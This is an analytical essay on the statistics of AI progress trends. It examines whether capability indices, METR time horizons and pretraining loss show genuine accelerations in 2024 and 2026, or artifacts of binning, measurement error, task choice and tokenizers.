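The paleontologist Philip Gingerich found the same pattern in 1983 in 521 rates of evolution from laboratory experiments, species that had colonized new places, and fossils. He attributed it partly to reversals averaging out over long intervals and partly to comparing a narrow range of changes over a very wide range of times. If animals typically differ by 5% whether 10 or 10,000 years separate them, the rate over the shorter interval will be a thousand times higher.

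In 1984 Stephen Jay Gould objected that the smooth curve through these rates was an artifact. Researchers overlook very small changes and do not compare animals that have become too different, so the amount of change in the data varies little, and dividing it by time produces the curve. Sadler's result has a similar problem, because time appears on both axes of a chart of rate against interval. On logarithmic axes, the slope is 0 if change is steady, −1/2 if it follows a random walk and −1 if the amount of change is unrelated to time. A downward slope alone is weak evidence of bursts and gaps.

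Measurement error has a similar effect on AI trends. If the error in each ECI score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. For models released a year apart, that adds an error of about 2.5 points a year to the measured rate. For models released a month apart, it adds about 31 points a year, more than twice the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

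Best-so-far series make this worse because they include only gains, much as Sadler's short intervals tended to include only years with deposits. For example, o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points after 16 days, a rate of 55 points a year. No short interval in such a series can have a negative rate to offset it. Analysts should therefore compare rates only over intervals of similar length.

### Counting discoveries by year

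METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) shows how time bins affect the search for a break. It collected public counts of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and improved algorithms, and highlighted January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. Many of its comparisons set all of 2025 against part of 2026. The table shows four of its vulnerability counts, and the last column scales the 2026 figure up to a full year.

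| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Raw ratio | Ratio of yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These increases are too large for the choice of bins to explain, but the bins affect their size. Microsoft mostly publishes vulnerabilities in monthly batches, and the count ends on the day of the eighth batch. Scaling by batches instead of days lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 2.3.

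Yearly bins can also put a break in the wrong month. arXiv received 377 new combinatorics papers in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July it received 743. A yearly chart would suggest a jump at the start of 2026, but the monthly counts rose only after January.

Some series have too few data points to test for a break. Mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on a list by Ben Green between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. By mid-August 2026, researchers and AI systems had answered two more and half of another. Even if these count as three full solutions, the chance of seeing at least that many at the old pace was about 11%. The speed of the solver software Gurobi is measured once a year, so by August there were no measurements after the proposed breakpoint.

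The recorded date may also differ from the discovery date. Microsoft's dates show when it fixed and disclosed a vulnerability, not when someone found it. For problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, METR had to infer solution dates from the years of cited papers, and it treats the acceleration in the resulting data as very weak evidence. Delays like these can spread a sudden change over several bins or move it to a later one.

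### Testing trends in AI capability

Capability series have most of these problems at once. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR based its first suggestion of a 2024 speed-up on six data points. One benchmark in Epoch AI's study of acceleration had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little power to detect a break.

A recent slope is especially uncertain. If four models come out at equal intervals over six months, and each score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the 95% interval for their slope is about ±9 points a year. A true pace of 14 points a year could be estimated as 6 or 22.

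Uneven spacing also changes how much time the usual 15% rule excludes. Of the 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the first three are a sixth of the records but span a third of the time. Leaving out the first 15% of records would therefore exclude breakpoints over a much longer period than leaving out the first 15% of the time span.

Simulation can account for these features together. The analyst first assumes a steady trend and estimates how much individual models vary around it, including how much models from the same company tend to deviate in the same direction. The analyst then generates scores for all models on their actual release dates, selects the record-holders and runs the same search for a break. This is repeated at least a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of simulations with a break at least as strong as the one in the real data.

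The simulation has to start with all the models, because shuffling only the record-holders would not reproduce how a lucky score keeps later models off the list of records. The search must also include every choice the analyst tried, such as benchmarks, companies and curve shapes. Hansen's method does neither; it keeps the explanatory variables fixed and assumes uncorrelated errors, which is unrealistic for a best-so-far series.

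The simulation's result still depends on the steady trend it assumes. If the real trend curves smoothly, a straight-line simulation may correctly reject steady progress without providing evidence of a sudden break. An analyst can repeat the simulation with a smooth curve to distinguish a curve from a break. When an evaluator revises its scores, the analyst should rerun the whole procedure, because a changed score can affect both the slope and which models set records.

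Another approach is to fit a trend to early data and see whether it predicts later scores. In the invented series, a line fitted to the first five scores predicts 110 for the sixth model, which scored 113, and 118 for the tenth, which scored 129. Although the slope had doubled, the sixth through ninth scores each fell within their 95% forecast ranges, and only the tenth fell outside.

For a forecast test to detect a break, the held-out data have to begin near it. In one of Zivot's simulations, the level jumped halfway through 200 points. Forecasting the second half from the first half failed clearly, but forecasting the last 25 points from the first 175 showed no clear failure, because 75 of the points used to fit the line came after the jump.

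A test for a break at a date fixed in advance can use a lower critical value than one that searches for the date. A researcher could predict that a new training method will speed up progress from a certain month, publish that date along with the benchmark, the models to include and the test, and then run the test on later releases. Picking the date of a well-known event after seeing the chart doesn't justify the lower value, even if the event is a plausible cause, because the researcher could have picked a different event if the line had bent elsewhere. A preregistered test has to wait until there are enough new models to estimate a slope.

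## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 rests mainly on METR's time horizons and on ECI. In a March 2025 paper, first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points. When METR left out its shortest tasks, horizons grew from 2023 to 2025 at a rate within 11% of the overall rate since 2019, which is evidence against a speedup.

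In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI trend, using scores going back to December 2021. It fitted two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on release, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI's headline figure is a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

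The evidence for this break was moderate. One straight line explained 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, and the two joined lines explained 96.5%. The BIC favored the break by odds of 5.7 to 1, and it also favored the break in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the acceleration was a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both versions. The last two columns of the table compare each growth rate with the rate since 2019.

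| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Relative growth rate, old tasks | Relative growth rate, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The apparent speed-up therefore depends heavily on the start date and the tasks. With the old tasks, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days. With the new tasks, it was 107 to 161 days, entirely below that figure.

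The new tasks made recent progress look faster because they lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Later, fixing a mistake in the calculation had the opposite effect. It lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

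Epoch AI's latest estimate, from September 2026, compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models instead of comparing two periods. The estimated rates, quoted earlier, are 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model.

### How Epoch AI tested for a speed-up

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It compares kinds of curves by how well they would have forecast later models, since a close fit to past data does not guarantee good forecasts.

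Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, with the new tasks.
- A math index, built from answers to individual questions in several math benchmarks. It uses item response theory, the type of model behind ECI.
- A similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

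It prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only models that beat every earlier score, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record scores into daily series, one holding the score flat until the next record and the other drawing a straight line between records.

Drawing straight lines between records keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Suppose AI improves by a steady 12 points a year. A series that stays flat between records will be 6 points below the true trend on average with one release a year, but only 1 point below with six. If companies switched from the first schedule to the second, the flat series would gain an extra 5 points even though progress had not sped up.

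Epoch AI then fitted eight curves. In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group |
| One or two segments | Straight line with at most one break, chosen by BIC | May change once |
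| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Increases, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Increases steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Increases |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | Increases by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The time-horizon data are logarithms, so the straight line means that time horizons measured in hours grow exponentially, and the exponential curve means that their doubling time keeps shrinking.

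To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a cutoff and used it to forecast later scores. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for math and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated forecast errors for the next observation and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and used the six-month error as its main test.

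Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points by leaving out one release at a time or, in the daily series, a tenth of the days at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

On ECI, time horizons and the math index, the results strongly favored a speed-up over a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

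On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the test has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so this comparison could easily miss a break in the trend.

Epoch AI chose the reasoning split after seeing how important reasoning models had become. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to these models because they did not exist yet. This weakens the case for the split more than the case for a speed-up, because several curves that steepen over time also did well.

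The three measures that sped up also cover similar skills, mainly programming and math. These subjects suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Why the new rate is uncertain

Epoch AI found good evidence that the rate of progress had changed, but could not say exactly what the new rate was. Curves that nearly match over past data can imply different rates today and rates that differ even more later.

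Suppose one trend gains 6 points a year for 18 months and then 14 points a year. Another follows the quadratic 4.5·t + 1.8·t², with t in years. Over the first three years, they are never more than 1.8 points apart, about the typical error of one recent ECI score. At the end of year three, the first is rising by 14 points a year and the second by 15.3. Two years later, they are 9.5 points apart.

The same problem appears in time horizons. Moss's four fits, discussed earlier, gave very different dates for when models would reach a one-month horizon. The average forecast was September 2028 with steady exponential growth, January 2028 with a power law and November 2027 with a quadratic. In the fourth fit, progress levels off and models almost never reach one month. With steady exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

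Someone on METR's side replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would rule out some of these curves. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the older data contained a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss's main dataset begins at about the time of the kink, so the curves' similar fit to that dataset is not evidence against a break in 2024.

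Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement affects estimates of what AI models can do reliably now, but if every model's horizon were off by the same factor, the growth rate would not change.

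### A slow year before the break

The rate before the break is also uncertain because it depends on a few old scores. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the frontier rose by 16.8 points in the 15 months from Google's GLaM to GPT-4, or 13 points a year. In the following year it rose by only 0.8 points. The rate of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 is an average of a fast period and a near standstill, so the change in 2024 looks partly like the end of an unusually slow year.

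However, the early scores are very uncertain. GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116, and GPT-4's from 115 to 133. Epoch AI advises caution with pre-2023 data and says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

The result also holds when a questionable score is replaced. In the December data, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores only 127.2 and the September 2024 version scores 132.7. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro among the records, the best break moves to early May 2024 and the acceleration grows from 1.85-fold to about twofold.

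### A break before the first reasoning models

The break seems too early to have been caused by reasoning models, which are the obvious explanation. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024.

Part of the mismatch comes from the method. A fit made of two joined lines can't include a jump, so when scores jump, the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the higher scores afterwards. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fits, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines would meet in early February 2024 if the reasoning line were extended backwards. A joined fit could therefore put a break in the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September of that year.

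Non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up, though. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the year from then to GPT-4.5. A line fitted to the nine non-reasoning models that set records in that second year rises by 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as that, but more than twice as fast as Epoch AI's full non-reasoning line.

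This comparison starts right after the slow year, which makes the non-reasoning models' progress look faster. But their progress still speeds up, from 6.4 points a year to 10.8, if GPT-4's lower-scoring June 2023 version replaces the March version. Something other than long reasoning therefore probably contributed to the speedup.

Epoch AI lists three changes that happened within a few months of each other: models used more computing power to answer questions, companies did more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models began to write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can improve a model that answers immediately, so its effects could have appeared before the first reasoning models. If companies adopted the extra reinforcement learning at different times, as in nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI and Anthropic, there would be no single clear date when the frontier changed.

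### The argument that progress is leveling off

Others have read the same period as the steep part of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted this curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and σ is the same S-curve that ECI uses. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half of γ, and then slows. In the best fit, that point falls on 6 June 2025, so growth was already slowing when the paper appeared in February 2026.

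The S-curve fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But the comparison favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on the newest model's 162-minute horizon adds 262 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100% error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon adds only 25. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

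Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model. Each technology follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can keep rising roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, the underlying models reached their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026, after which progress would level off without another breakthrough.

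This could explain 2024, since a new technology could have raised the growth rate just as gains from an older one were running out. But Ge and colleagues had too few models to test the explanation on data they had not used in the fit. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the argument and calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

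New models soon contradicted the simple S-curve. The frontier's horizon was about 1.7 hours at the inflection point, so the curve implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15, and the interval around its estimate included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval that began at 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but that increase is too small to explain the gap.

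Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this failure to argue that exponential growth must end eventually, but not necessarily when someone happens to analyze it. METR makes the more technical objection that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. This objection also applies to Ge and colleagues' second model, but Opus 4.6 alone does not refute that model, because it predicted no leveling-off until mid-2026.

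### Whether ECI and time horizons share an artifact

If two independent measures speed up at about the same time, the speedup is more likely to be real. Lewis argues that ECI and time horizons are not independent, because evaluators choose tests that can distinguish current models. As reasoning models arrived, evaluators introduced many new tests of math, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models do best. Adding such tests can make an index rise faster, as in the earlier example of coding and knowledge.

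As evidence, Lewis compares benchmarks' slopes in ECI, which determine how quickly scores rise with ability. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when a setting that pulls the slopes towards each other is turned off.

METR's tasks are similarly divided, with roughly the easiest quarter very short and most of the rest longer. On long tasks, as on long exact-match answers, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of success. METR's curve, however, uses a single slope for tasks of all lengths. Lewis suggests that steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

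Epoch AI's other two measures fit this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, shows no speed-up. The math index seems to speed up less than ECI does. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and acknowledges that the apparent pattern in the math data may not be real.

The choice of tasks can have a large effect on the estimated speed-up. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the two versions covered mostly the same models. The estimated speed-up over the long-run rate rose from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold.

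The steeper slopes in ECI are weaker evidence. If a benchmark's slope is 1.5 times as steep, a given gain in ability produces a larger gain in scores, but ECI accounts for the slope when it converts scores back into ability. Steep slopes therefore create a speed-up only if the new tests also favor skills in which recent models have improved unusually fast.

METR's early analysis without the shortest tasks is also evidence against a large effect from combining short and long tasks. If the short tasks had slowed the measured trend, removing them should have made growth much faster, but the growth rates with and without them were within 11% of each other. However, that analysis ended in March 2025, so it covered only the first months of the suspected speed-up.

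The argument is hard to settle with more statistics. Lewis expects the speed-up to remain if ECI's curves had a different shape, and to shrink only slightly if the index used only benchmarks older than the models they test. But Lewis would not take either result as proof that general ability sped up. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about general AI capability, and weaker against the claim that models began to improve faster at math and programming, because those are the skills the tests measure.

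### A one-off gain or a lasting change

The explanations for 2024 imply different paths afterwards:

| Explanation | Expected path after 2024 |
|---|---|
| Models learned to reason at length, a single improvement | A jump, then the old pace |
| Companies increased reinforcement learning from a low level | A faster pace until this training uses a large share of computing power, then a slowdown |
| Reasoning follows its own S-curve | A faster pace for a few years, then a plateau |
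| AI helps to develop better AI | A lasting speed-up that may grow |
| Evaluators changed the tests | A pace that depends on which tests they add next |

Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If horizons doubled every 131 days for two years and then returned to doubling every 196 days, they would stay about 3.6 times as long as they would have been without the speed-up. AI would remain about a year ahead of the old trend.

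The ECI scores rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. If reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year after September 2024, the frontier would have reached about 148 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, and the lower end of its interval was 159.3.

Time horizons are a poor measure of progress since then. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and single tasks now strongly affect the results. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or almost six months of progress at the pace since 2023. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artifact.

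Poleg's chart in *Old/New*, which includes a model from April 2026, gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. METR found 131 days in January, so the first models of 2026 did not noticeably change the average pace since 2023.

ECI can still measure the newest models. Progress on it seemed to slow for two months after Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6, slightly less than Fable 5. By 13 August, Epoch AI's trend line had risen to 164.5, two points above the record, but a gap of that size was well within the usual scatter.

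Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173 in November, 10.5 points above Fable 5, which is evidence in the other direction. Epoch AI's line implied a gain of about 6 points over the five months between the two, and the old non-reasoning pace implied less than 3. One score cannot show that progress has sped up again, but this one is hard to reconcile with a return to the old pace or with the plateau that Ge and colleagues' second model predicted for the second half of 2026.

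## Why training loss shows a break in 2026 and capability indices do not

OpenAI's training loss shows a break in early 2026, sharper than the 2024 breaks in ECI and time horizons. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki regards pretraining as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in little space, and argues that most other AI techniques use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

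The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | November 2026, unreleased | 0.732 |

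Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.008 in the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, but o3, released two months later, had a loss close to GPT-4o's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed improvement starting with GPT-5.3.

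### METR's two-segment fit

In Cotra and Denain's fit, loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios of about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The ratio varies so much because the earlier rate, which it divides by, is close to zero. If the earlier trend is measured only from GPT-4 to o3, loss falls by 0.004 a year, and the later rate is about 40 times as fast. A line through GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each of which had a lower loss than the one before, falls by almost 0.04 a year, which makes the later rate a little over four times as fast. The difference between the two rates varies less, at 0.134 a year in METR's fit and about 0.15 and 0.12 in the other two.

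METR left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. That model has no release date, so including it would have mixed two kinds of date in one series. Its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which equals ten weeks of progress at the new rate or 16 months at the old one. Including it would have made the second segment steeper.

### Whether the measurement created the break

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small sample makes each model's measured loss noisier. But every model gets the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and largely cancels out in comparisons between models.

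A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could matter more. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. What a model fails to predict in a whole text is

total surprise = loss per token × number of tokens

If the new tokenizer splits the sample into 5% fewer tokens than the old one, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement between the two models would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. The trend before 2026 would be steeper and the speed-up smaller. However, the switch cannot explain the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI later changed to a tokenizer that produces more tokens. Reporting the loss per byte of text would prevent tokenizer changes from distorting the comparison.

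Training data can also affect how well a model predicts a fixed test text. A model trained on more code in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has improved at nothing else. Because a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets from different years and compared their benchmark scores.

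In Patel and Han's experiments, better data produced a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods produced a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, but if the same holds at the frontier, a change in training data is a likely cause of a sudden fall in loss. Testing the same base models on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was general.

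### What scaling laws predict

Standard scaling laws predict that the loss curve flattens out. They describe loss as

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and the floor is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because some text is unpredictable. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each yearly fall is smaller than the last. For the curve to steepen, compute has to grow faster or something else has to improve.

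Nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki's post names this as one of the difficulties with limits based on loss. The floor strongly affects how big an improvement the fall in loss represents. The table shows how much compute it would take to get from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's by scaling alone. It assumes that halving the loss above the floor takes 90 times as much compute, the rate that Fogelson and colleagues took from published scaling laws, and that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates.

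| Assumed floor | Compute relative to GPT-4.5 | Training compute | First-year fall if compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 4.2× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 33× | 2.1 × 10^27 | 0.06 |

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. If OpenAI had kept up with that growth, its loss should have fallen by 0.06 to 0.19 a year even without better methods. It fell by 0.022 a year until 2026, and the rate since then is within the expected range. The slow years therefore look at least as strange as the fast one. This calculation is rough, because the scaling laws come from ordinary text and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 could be off by a factor of five.

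The level of the loss in November 2026 is not surprising either. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4.5, it would have reached about 16 times GPT-4.5's level by then, which is within the table's estimate of 2.5 to 33 times for GPT-6.2 Astra. The break may therefore mark a return to normal scaling after a long pause.

### A backlog, larger runs or faster research

gw's criticism of METR's post centers on the pause of about two years in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining. gw describes this failure as common knowledge. The pause was followed around March 2026 by a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as the combined result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession.

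gw also checks the timing. GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, was probably the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which leaves five or six months between it and Spud. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so a new run would have fitted into that gap. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the null hypothesis to beat and considers it a mistake that METR's post did not include it.

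The losses fit the later part of this account better than a single release that brought everything at once. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from 14 months earlier, so most of the fall to 0.761 came after April.

Larger runs could explain the break even without a backlog, but Anthropic's experience shows that they are not always necessary. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now drive most progress, so training compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is.

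The third possibility is that research itself became faster, perhaps because AI did more of it. This is plausible, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025 and attributes most of the speedup to AI. But a doubling would be too small to explain the break in training loss. If OpenAI's pretraining research had sped up by the same factor, its loss would have fallen by about 0.044 a year, less than a third of the actual rate. Pachocki also expects the main effect to come later. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

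### Why a few releases cannot settle it

The steep part of the trend covers nine months. If each large run takes three or four months, there was time for only two or three in a row. A line with a bend but no step also turns any sudden drop into a slope, as it did with the 2024 break in ECI. Suppose that loss fell from 0.88 to 0.82 with one model in spring and to 0.76 with another in autumn, and that OpenAI then returned to its old pace. The fit would look much like METR's, but the forecasts would differ greatly:

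| | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in November 2027, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Time until a released model reaches 0.68–0.70 | 5 to 6 months | 3 to 4 years |

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities in the range in the last row. The shape of the curve therefore matters to the proposed limits on loss, because companies might have half a year or several years to meet the safety conditions for the next limit.

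Dating models by release adds to the uncertainty. If GPT-6.2 Astra's base model did solve the Navier–Stokes problem, it existed by early September, two months before its release. Moving that model alone to September would raise the second slope from 0.156 to about 0.21 a year. If every model had the same two-month delay before release, the slopes would stay the same and only the breakpoint would move.

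Two kinds of data would help most to separate the explanations. One is the training compute of each base model and the date its pretraining ended. The other is results from small training runs that use each year's methods and data with the same amount of compute, as in Patel and Han's study of public methods.

| Explanation | Small runs with equal compute | Later frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of improvements | Loss fell steadily through 2024 and 2025 | Slower progress once OpenAI has caught up |
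| Larger training runs | Little change in 2026 | Fast progress while compute keeps growing |
| Faster research | Loss started falling faster shortly before 2026 | Continued fast progress |

More than one explanation can be true, and small runs can miss methods that help only at large scale. But without such data, more points on the same chart would mainly show whether the fast pace continues, not what causes it.

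### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses back to Claude 1. 机器之心 gives the values below, along with scores on Anthropic's version of ECI. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic announced the model in November.

| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
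| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
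| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

METR added a comment on these data to its post. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. METR sees the change less clearly than in OpenAI's loss, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. It warns against comparing the two series directly because the companies used different test data.

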